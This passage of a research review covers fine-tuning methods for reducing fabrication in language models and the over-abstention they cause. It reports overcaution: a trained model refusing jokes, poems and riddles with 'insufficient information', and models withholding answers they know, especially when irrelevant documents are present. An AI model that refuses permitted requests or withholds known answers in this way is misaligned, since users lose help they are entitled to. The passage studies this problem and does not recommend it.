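FLAME brought no gain here, unlike in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. Their base model was more than 17 times as large, so its own answers probably contained fewer fabrications. UNIT-cut had the best trade-off, avoiding nearly 3,000 false claims while losing almost no true ones. Recall Rewrite avoided about 7,000 false claims but lost half of the true ones.

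FActScore overstates Recall Rewrite's performance. The score is the average share of supported claims per answer, and it counts every abstention as fully supported. A model that abstained on all 500 people would therefore score 100. Excluding abstentions, Recall Rewrite would score about 52 instead of 76.4.

Even the rise from 36.0% to 56.2% partly reflects which people the model wrote about. For the 248 people with a biography from both models, 49% of the original model's claims were true, compared with 56% for Recall Rewrite. About 12 of the 20 points therefore come from abstaining on people the original model described very inaccurately, and about 8 from writing more accurately about the rest.

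The abstentions were mostly well chosen. The Recall Rewrite model declined to write about 252 people, and for 224 of them, the original model had got fewer than 40% of its claims right. The original model had been mostly right about only one of the 252, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

The pattern was less clear on WildHalu, a set of 500 subjects from areas such as computing, finance and culture. About half of the subjects have no Wikipedia page. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, and the model trained with it abstained on 55 subjects. The original model had mostly been right about eight of these, including Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, for which all 21 of its claims were correct.

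Training on the rewritten data sometimes brought out knowledge that the original model had failed to use. Asked about Monocle3, the original model described a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described software for analysing gene activity in single cells. But when the Recall Rewrite model guessed, it was no more reliable. Its description of Glaceon, a Pokémon, contained 15 false claims, compared with four in the original model's.

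### Varying only the share of known claims

These comparisons change several things at once, including how many abstentions the data contains. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test in which every condition had 302 abstention examples and the same 1,777 prompts with ordinary answers. They varied only which claims they kept in the ordinary answers. The share in the first column refers to claims that depend on knowledge.

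| Known claims in the training answers | Abstentions, biographies | Abstentions, WildHalu | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 97 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 45 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 22 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The same number of abstention examples led to 214 abstentions on biographies in one condition and 4 in another. Abstention examples therefore seem to have little effect if the other demonstrations contain facts the model doesn't know. When the model knows all the claims, the data fits a simple rule of answering if the subject is familiar and abstaining if it isn't. Unknown claims contradict that rule because they are examples of answering confidently about unfamiliar subjects. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the target responses in the unfamiliar examples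 it was trained on.

It is also the most direct support so far for Schulman and Goldberg's argument, since it concerns fabrication and not just forgetting. But the test used only one base model and one dataset, and the researchers didn't sort the test subjects by what the base model knew. The training answers with no known claims were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims instead of 16.5.

Much of Recall Rewrite's lead depends on combining rewriting with abstention examples. When Becker and colleagues kept the normal Recall Rewrite filter but cut the abstention examples from 302 to 100, abstentions on biographies fell from 252 to 66. The share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut.

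With the number of abstention examples held at 100, a stricter filter raised the share of supported claims in biographies to 49.8%. The filter required three questions with two entailing answers each, instead of two questions with at least one. It removed nearly half of the claims that depended on knowledge.

### Needless abstentions

The Recall Rewrite model also abstained where no knowledge was needed. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it responded to 30 of the 541 prompts with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." Most of these prompts asked for jokes, poems, riddles or opinions. It scored 54.3% overall, compared with 57.5% for the model trained on the original answers. The two models scored almost the same on the prompts where the Recall Rewrite model didn't abstain.

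The cause was in the training data, where the rewriter had replaced the answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with abstentions. In seven cases it did so without having removed any claims, including for a logic puzzle that asked whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. Code made up 64 of the 114 abstentions where the filter had removed at most a quarter of the claims that depended on knowledge. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding the rewriter to abstain when it has removed nothing, but this would fix only the seven clearest cases.

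UnknownBench pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones. In one part, the unanswerable questions are real searches with a noun replaced by an invented one. Recall Rewrite raised abstention on these from 51% to 79%. Abstention on the answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to 47%, as calculated from the published precision and recall. Some of those abstentions may be correct, because a small model may not know the answer. But the model's accuracy at distinguishing the two kinds of question rose only slightly, from 63.3% to 65.9%.

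### Later training stages and cost

Other training can also make a model more cautious. Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with the checkpoints that OLMo 3 7B's developers published after each stage of training.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Abstentions, biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Official, after DPO | 200 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
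| Official, after RLVR | 229 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| OpenAssistant, original answers | 3 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| OpenAssistant, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

A model trained with Recall Rewrite on about 3,500 demonstrations, with no later training stages, did better than the finished official model on WildHalu, though not on biographies. The official model's training had many other aims, so this result doesn't show which complete training recipe is better. It does suggest that better demonstrations can provide some of the benefit of later stages. Nobody has tested whether the gains add up when both are used.

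The pipeline cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per demonstration, mostly for writing the questions. At that rate, a million demonstrations, about as many as in Tülu 3's dataset, would cost roughly $12,700. The base model would also have to generate about 115 million short answers. Becker and colleagues consider the method currently too expensive for large datasets. The fees seem modest for a large developer, and only about a third of them recur with a new base model. The developer can reuse the claims and questions, which depend only on the human answers, so GPT-5 mini only has to judge the new model's answers and rewrite the demonstrations.

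### Changing the loss on risky facts

A developer can also leave the text unchanged and adjust how strongly the model learns from it. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) started with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a large model, and marked the words that state facts. Each sentence also has a risk score between 0 and 1, which is higher if its facts are poorly supported. If a sentence relies on an earlier one with a higher score, it takes on that higher score.

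PRISM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss at the marked words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\big(-\log(1 - p_t)\big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the target token, $N$ is the number of marked tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight $\alpha_t$ is the risk score if the penalty applies and zero otherwise. The penalty discourages high confidence in risky facts. At a risk score of 0.5, a target token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 1.15 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.35.

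PRISM's penalty applies only if the target token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after the intended reduction in probability. This limits what PRISM can do about unknown facts. If the model would have chosen a different birthplace from the one in the demonstration, the penalty does not apply, and the ordinary loss still teaches the model the unfamiliar birthplace. The risk scores also measure how well supported a sentence is, not whether the particular model knows it.

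With PRISM, the average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Average scores on general tests also rose. Qwen3-4B's factual gain may be noise, since a smaller penalty lowered its score to 73.7. More importantly, the factual tests supplied the models with reference text or retrieved passages, so the results are weak evidence about whether PRISM reduces fabrication from memory.

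Xu and colleagues also ran NOVA, which selects familiar demonstrations, on the same data. On the factual tests, it did slightly better than ordinary SFT for Qwen3-4B and clearly better for Qwen3-8B, but it lowered Llama's score from 71.5 to 67.2.

### Marking which thoughts are reliable

Models that reason before answering offer another place to separate known from unknown claims. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, let the model explore uncertain ideas in its reasoning but trained it to leave them out of the answer. They call this calibration-aware generation and build the data as follows:

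1. The model reasons about a prompt and writes an answer.
2. An automatic checker splits each reasoning step into claims and looks for evidence with a search engine.
3. The step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
4. GPT-5 edits the answer so that it depends only on reliable steps, and either removes or tones down the rest.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the labelled reasoning and the edited answer.

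The trained model then writes its own labels as it reasons, without using a search engine. In a sample of 1,000 training answers, editing raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. As with Evidence Rewrite, the check uses outside evidence, so a lucky guess counts as reliable.

The main measure, VeriScore, avoids FActScore's bias towards abstention. If $S$ claims are supported, $p$ is their share of all the claims in the answer and $K$ is the number of correct claims expected for that kind of prompt, the score is

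$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}, \qquad r = \min(S/K,\, 1).$$

An abstention contains no supported claims and scores zero. By this measure, half of Recall Rewrite's biographies would get nothing.

Across five sets of prompts, the average score rose from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained to decline whole answers scored 44.2 and 24.2, respectively. Qwen3-14B averaged 69.7 when trained on edited answers without the reliability labels, so the labels account for more than half of its gain.

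The labels also affect what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels in the reasoning to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. With the labels unchanged, the Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter than before training, while their reasoning was only 3% to 13% shorter.

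## Matching demonstrations to skills as well as facts

A model can lack skills as well as facts. A demonstration may contain a proof, a program or a long calculation with steps that the model can't carry out reliably. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the text of those steps, so it may learn to write something that looks like a solution without learning to solve the problem. But a method, unlike most facts, can be reused on many problems, so a demonstration that is too hard for the model today can still teach it something useful. The case for keeping demonstrations within the model's abilities is therefore weaker for skills than for facts.

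Small gaps in skill matter most in long solutions. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. A teacher that gets 99.9% of steps right will produce an error-free 100-step solution about 90% of the time, while a student that gets 99% right will do so about 37% of the time.

The problem can arise even when the model has all the facts. Suppose an expert multiplies two-digit numbers mentally, with 98% accuracy, and uses a calculator for anything larger. In 100 demonstrations, the expert uses the calculator 30 times and writes the product directly the other 70 times, such as 4,042 for 47 × 86. A model that copies this habit but gets only 60% of two-digit products right will make about 28 mistakes in those 70, compared with one or two for the expert.

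Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and the calculator is always right but using it deducts 0.1 points. Using it then gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right without it is below 90%. The expert uses the calculator when it helps the expert, but the model should use it for all 100 problems. As with "I don't know", the right target depends on the model's own ability. A developer can test the model's mental arithmetic and, where it is unreliable, add calculator calls to the demonstrations.

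### Copying ChatGPT's style

In an early test of whether models can copy another model's skills, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on public conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the LLaMA base model to 98% or 99% after fine-tuning, about the same as for ChatGPT.

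Training on more conversations brought little or no improvement on tests of knowledge and coding, while using a larger base model helped substantially. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17% to 10% after training on the conversations. Some of this drop may be due to the marking, which required an exact match and so penalized conversational answers. Training instead on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised the score to 22%. That gain may also come partly from learning the format, so neither result cleanly measures a change in knowledge. It is clearer that people who don't check the facts can think a model has copied another's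 abilities when it has copied only its style.

### Reasoning traces that are too hard for small models

Developers now often train small models on reasoning traces, the written working that a stronger model produces before its answer. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark's 7,500-problem training set. They compared long traces, which explore and reconsider several approaches, with short ones. They also compared solutions from a large teacher model with solutions from a small one. They kept only problems that both teachers had solved, so differences in correctness can't explain the results. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models' average scores on five maths tests.

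| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Short traces were better for students with up to 3 billion parameters, and long traces were better for larger students. The evidence on teachers is weaker, since only three of the ten students did better with the small teacher. Some of the differences could also be due to chance. One of the five tests, the AIME exam, has 30 problems, and two of them account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap between long and short traces for the 3-billion-parameter model.

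The gap depends on more than size, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in maths had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size. Fine-tuning most changed the probabilities of stylistic words such as "wait" and "but", which suggests that much of what the students learned was style.

To address this, the researchers mixed one long trace with every four short ones. This raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training on long traces and 576 after training on short ones. Mixing large-teacher and small-teacher solutions in the same ratio gave 45.8. However, the researchers reported the ratio that scored best on these same tests, so the advantage may be smaller on new ones.

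*Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, comparing student models with their own scores before fine-tuning. Even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 50% to 45% after training on 8,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In Qwen models of various sizes, the share of answers that included reflection or checking rose from under 5% to about 75%, so the students had learned to check their work before they could do the work well.

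They also tested the students on arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which need no specialist knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped by 30% while its answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. Students repeated "wait" and restated equations but kept making similar mistakes.

### Choosing answers that suit the student

A developer can collect several correct solutions to each problem and select the one that best suits the student, instead of using one teacher for every problem. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that the obvious choice, the solution to which the student gives the highest probability, is too conservative. They trained five base models on traces from 11 teachers, and the strongest teachers often didn't produce the best students. For example, a 3-billion-parameter student averaged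 33.3% on maths tests after learning from a 4-billion-parameter teacher, but 29.6% after learning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, looks for text that the student is unlikely to write but doesn't find strange:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the student's probability for token $k$ of the solution, and $r_k$ is that token's rank among all the tokens the student could have written next. A lower ratio is better.

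In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead based the choice on an estimate of how fast the student's loss would fall. They defined this rate as the squared size of the loss gradient divided by the loss, and estimated it from the student's predictions without computing the gradient. The table applies both measures to a single-token target.

| Student's view of the target token | Rank-surprisal ratio (lower is better) | LARK's estimated rate (higher is better) |
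|---|---|---|
| First choice, probability 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.09 |
| Second choice, probability 0.1, behind a token with 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| 100th choice, probability 0.001, first choice has 0.6 | 14.5 | 0.20 |

Both measures favor the middle case. The student learns almost nothing from the first token, and the third is too far from anything the student would write. Maximizing the LARK rate directly would put all the weight on a single solution, so the method also penalizes large departures from equal weights.

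In the tests by Yang, Lai and colleagues, each method chose one of 33 candidate solutions for each of 5,000 problems. The table gives the students' average scores.

| Selection method | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Most probable | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
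| Best single teacher | 77.4 | 28.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 34.2 |

For most students, choosing the most probable solution was little better than choosing at random. Choosing by the ratio did far better, though only about as well as using the best single teacher. With the ratio, a developer doesn't have to train the student on every teacher's answers to find out which teacher is best.

Other methods apply a similar idea while building the data. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a search for solutions that are correct and within the student's reach, because small departures from the student's usual style add up over a long trace. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the student chooses among possible continuations while the teacher is still writing.

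### Targets in the model's own words

A developer can also have the student write the targets. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed Llama 2 7B Chat each reference answer and asked it to write its own version. For maths problems, they kept the reference answer if the model's version reached a different final answer.

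On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 29.4% before training, 31.9% after training on the original solutions and 34.4% after training on its own rewritten versions. Rewriting also protected other skills. Training on the original function-call examples lowered the GSM8K score to 21.5%, while training on the rewritten ones left it at 29.1%. Self-distillation similarly protected known facts.

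Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had the model correct its own attempts instead. The student sees only the prompt $x$ and writes an answer. A second copy of the model, the teacher, also sees an expert demonstration $c$, and training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's by reducing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big),$$

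where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi$ the teacher. In practice, they found that the KL divergence in the opposite direction worked best.

The method works only if the teacher can learn from a demonstration in its prompt. On a test of choosing software tools, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with a suitable demonstration. On science questions, the method beat ordinary SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion, but did worse than SFT at 3 billion, where the model made poor use of the demonstrations. Training with the method also took about four times as long as with SFT.

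Style can also be mismatched in the other direction, when a model that reasons at length learns from brief answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model on medical answers without reasoning traces. Ordinary SFT shortened the model's responses and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while their method raised accuracy to 43.7%.

However, a model that has seen the solution knows more than the same model working alone. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct answers. In one set the model had worked alone, and in the other it had seen a full solution first. On a sample of 100 problems, seeing the solution cut the number of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" from about 183 per answer to 9.

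| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written after seeing the solution | 20.2% | 65.5% |

All the training answers were correct and in the model's own words, but those it wrote after seeing the solution taught it to express more confidence than its ability justified. Those answers were also much shorter, about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000, so the missing expressions of doubt may not explain the whole drop. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) adds evidence from five models trained on their own correct traces with expressions of doubt suppressed. All five got worse on AIME 2024, including a 32-billion-parameter model that fell from 80% to 43%.

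Kim and colleagues found that correcting the student's own attempts worked well in chemistry but didn't remove the problem in maths. They attribute the difference partly to the range of tasks, since confident shortcuts work on familiar kinds of problem but fail on new ones. Giving the teacher only the final write-up, without the reasoning behind it, reduced the damage.

### Learning beyond present ability

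If demonstrations could only reinforce skills a model already had, a model could never learn to solve new problems by copying a stronger one. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A rise in pass@1 may only mean that the model solves the same problems more reliably, while a rise at large $k$ suggests that it can solve problems it couldn't before.

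By this measure, demonstrations can extend ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on a stronger model's traces kept a pass@k well above its base model's as $k$ grew. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@k rose substantially for a small model.

The drop that Luo, Li and colleagues found was also temporary for most students. The 14-billion-parameter model passed its original score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered after 32,000. Only the smallest models had still not recovered after 220,000 traces. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored 11%, down from 14%, and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 15%, down from 24%. A few thousand hard demonstrations can therefore harm a model that many more would help,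 whereas the usual advice on unfamiliar facts is to include fewer of them.

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a model on expert solutions to problems it had failed in all 32 attempts. The trained model beat the original on every test, and the margin grew with $k$. Reinforcement learning on the same problems made the model worse because it overfitted to a few lucky successes. Giving the model only the final answer and asking it to work out the reasoning also did poorly on hard problems. However, 32 failures don't prove that the model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time would fail all 32 attempts about half the time.

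Training only on problems that the model can already solve has the opposite limitation. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares a model trained on 800,000 teacher answers with one trained only on questions that the base model could sometimes answer. It concludes that a teacher extends a student's ability by supplying new knowledge, not through new reasoning patterns alone. The two training sets probably also differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a test that changed only the difficulty would provide.

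### The useful range of difficulty

The best demonstrations seem to be slightly harder than what the model can do reliably, with steps that are unlikely but plausible under the model. The clearest evidence on difficulty comes from reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with artificial problems that need a known number of operations. Pre-training had covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning on these improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20.

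A model also needs the component skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that developers should teach any missing ones in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. This fits the finding that a small model specialized in maths learned more from difficult traces than a general one did.

No fixed success rate marks the limit of useful difficulty, and nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, where a program can check the answers. For skills, a developer can reasonably include demonstrations somewhat beyond the model's ability, as long as there are enough of them and small models also get easier examples. The developer still needs to test separately whether the model knows the facts in those demonstrations, because a solution may use a method worth learning but also state a date the model has never learned.

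The range also changes during training. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that focuses on problems near the model's current limit. At first it helped mainly with easy and medium problems, but with longer training the model improved on harder ones too. Demonstrations chosen for the base model may be too easy later, so developers may need to test the model and choose new demonstrations between rounds of training.

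## When the model withholds answers it has

A model that learns to say "I don't know" usually starts saying it about some facts it knows. The Recall Rewrite model declined to tell jokes. After training with the strictest threshold, Llama 2 7B Chat withheld 43% of the answers it had reliably given before. How bad this over-abstention looks depends on the measure, and some common measures give a model a higher score for it.

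### Four outcomes and what the measures count

Test questions fall into four groups, depending on whether the model knew the answer before abstention training and whether it answers or abstains afterwards. Abstaining on a known question is over-abstention, and answering an unknown one usually produces a fabrication. This sorting is imperfect because a model sometimes gets a known question wrong or an unknown one right.

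Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of the 100 questions on a test. The table compares three invented versions of that model. Version A answers every question. Version B answers 34 known questions and 18 unknown ones. Version C answers 4 known questions and abstains on the other 96. For simplicity, every answer to a known question is right and every answer to an unknown one is wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B | C |
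|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answered ÷ all questions | 100% | 52% | 4% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Right ÷ answered | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Precision of abstention | Unknown and abstained ÷ all abstentions | No abstentions | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Recall of abstention | Unknown and abstained ÷ all unknown | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Over-conservativeness | Known and abstained ÷ all known | 0% | 15% | 90% |
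| Truthful rate | (Right + unknown and abstained) ÷ all questions | 40% | 76% | 64% |

C has the best accuracy on attempted questions and the best recall of abstention, although it withholds 36 of the 40 answers it has. Its abstention precision also looks respectable, because 60 of the 100 questions are unknown and even a model that abstained at random would score 60%.

Over-conservativeness comes from *Alignment for Honesty*, where Yang, Chern and colleagues paired it with a prudence score. Prudence is the recall of abstention, excluding unknown questions that the fine-tuned model now gets right. Their honesty score is the average of prudence and (100% − over-conservativeness). A scores 50%, B 77.5% and C 55%, so needless abstentions do count against C.

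Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, object that the honesty score can favor the model that makes more mistakes. In their example, a model starts with 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. One fine-tuned version ends with 30 right and 20 wrong, and another with 30 right and 15 wrong. The second is more useful, but its honesty score is lower, at 0.794 against 0.8. It learned five new answers but withheld 15 that the model already had, compared with 10 for the first version, and the score penalizes the extra withholding more than it credits the learning. Whether this is a flaw depends on the score's purpose, since users care about the totals but a researcher studying over-abstention wants to know about the 15 withheld answers.

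Their alternative, the truthful helpfulness score, simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = c - w\,\frac{c_0}{w_0},$$

where $c$ and $w$ are the shares of all questions that the fine-tuned model gets right and wrong, and $c_0$ and $w_0$ are the original model's shares. It gives A 0, B 22 and C 4 (in percentage points). However, the cost of a wrong answer depends on how good the original model was. If that model was right two-thirds of the time, each wrong answer cancels two right ones. If it was right one-third of the time, each cancels only half of one. The harm a wrong answer does to a user has no such connection to the original model's accuracy.

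### Opposite labels and outdated labels

Zhu and colleagues trace over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data. The first arises when near-identical questions have opposite labels. Suppose a model gets the capital of one Belizean district right and the capital of a neighbouring district wrong, partly by luck. The usual procedure trains the model to answer the first question and abstain on the second, although it represents the two questions in almost the same way. The model can therefore fit the data only by giving abstention some probability on both.

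To find such pairs, the researchers compared the model's internal representation of each abstention example with those of the answered examples. They counted a conflict if the closest match had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. Conflicts were common across the models and datasets they tested.

The second conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer while the labels stay the same. A question the model failed before training may become answerable partway through, but its target is still "I don't know". To estimate how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 questions the model already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it again. On MMLU, the probability of the right answer rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%.

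That figure probably overstates the problem. It counts even tiny rises, and the corresponding share on TriviaQA was only 12%. Among MMLU questions that started at 50% or above, the probability rose for 13%, so the extra training may simply have made the model's probabilities less extreme. The R-Tuning experiments offer stronger evidence that labels go out of date, because ordinary fine-tuning taught LLaMA 7B to answer many ParaRel questions it had failed at first.

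### Filtering out the conflicts

The remedy, called CRaFT, removes examples likely to cause either conflict:

1. Measure how often the model answers each training question correctly and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity among ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy on questions the model already answers correctly and confidently, then measure again.
3. Drop the questions that the original model failed but the copy answers better.
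4. From the remaining questions, keep the known ones with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest.
5. Replace the unknown answers with "I don't know" and fine-tune the original model.

Step 4 leaves a gap between the two groups, so fewer similar questions get opposite labels. It also tends to leave out wrong answers that the model gives consistently, because their certainty is high.

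The table shows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers trained one set of models on MMLU and another on TriviaQA, and tested the TriviaQA models on Natural Questions as a new domain.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 |
| Original model, prompted to abstain | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 |
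| Ordinary abstention training | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

On MMLU, CRaFT raised the truthful helpfulness score from 20.4 to 34.0. It did so by abstaining more, although it is meant to reduce over-abstention. Compared with ordinary abstention training, it gave 12 fewer wrong answers and nearly 11 fewer right ones. Its score is much higher because the formula makes each wrong answer cancel about two right ones. If each cancelled only one, CRaFT would score 43.7 and ordinary abstention training 42.3. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT gave fewer right answers than ordinary abstention training in seven of eight comparisons.

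Some of this caution probably comes from the mixture, since both methods used four abstention examples for every answered one. With Llama 3, either filter alone improved the MMLU score, but the certainty filter alone lowered the TriviaQA score from 18.8 to 12.8.

### Abstention in new domains

The results on Natural Questions are worse. Llama 3 with CRaFT abstained on more than half of the questions, yet only 41% of the answers it gave were right, about the same as the 40% the original model got right when it answered every question. Simply prompting the original model to abstain worked better. 45% of the answers it attempted were right, and it gave far more right answers in total. Fine-tuning itself seems to be partly responsible, because a model trained on the true TriviaQA answers got only 21% of Natural Questions right.

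Transfer was better in other cases. After training on MMLU with CRaFT, Llama 3 abstained on 13% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, another multiple-choice exam, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 81% to 85%. Llama 2 also became more accurate on the questions it attempted in the Natural Questions dataset. Still, good results on one dataset don't guarantee that abstention will transfer to another.

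*From Reweighting to Rewriting* estimated how much each of 64,000 demonstrations affected a model's tendency to abstain on questions with unknown answers or false premises. In one demonstration that appeared to weaken this tendency, the question was whether two musical works were similar "or not something you know", and the target answer confidently compared them. The researchers then took the 1,600 demonstrations that seemed to weaken abstention most, replaced their target answers with abstentions, and retrained the model.

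Rewriting the selected demonstrations raised OLMo 2 7B's recall of abstention from 47% to 63%, compared with 50% for rewriting 1,600 random ones. Precision fell from 77% to 68%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Gains were largest on the two kinds of question the researchers targeted. On questions that lacked necessary details, rewriting the selected demonstrations often worked less well than rewriting random ones. This fits the idea that a model learns a separate fallback for each kind of question it recognizes. But the test used questions that nobody could answer, so it doesn't show whether, for example, abstention about unfamiliar athletes would carry over to unfamiliar chemicals.

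### When the prompt contains documents

Many assistants search for documents before they answer, and the search sometimes returns nothing useful. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested how this affects abstention. They used SliCK's categories to find questions that Qwen 2.5 7B could answer from memory, then varied the documents in the prompt and measured how often the model abstained on those questions.

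| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Abstention training with irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

Irrelevant documents made even the original model withhold more than a third of the answers it knew, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. R-Tuning's examples contained only questions, so they didn't train the model to ignore a useless document and answer from memory.

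Adding irrelevant documents to the training prompts reduced the problem but caused another. The model abstained on 17% of known questions even when one document contained the answer, apparently because it had learned to disregard documents. Its overall accuracy in that setting was 79%, compared with 86% for the original model. When Zhou and colleagues trained on relevant documents and always used the true answer as the target, the model stopped abstaining altogether. Abstention data for an assistant that searches therefore needs both useful and useless documents, with targets that depend on both what the documents contain and what the model knows.

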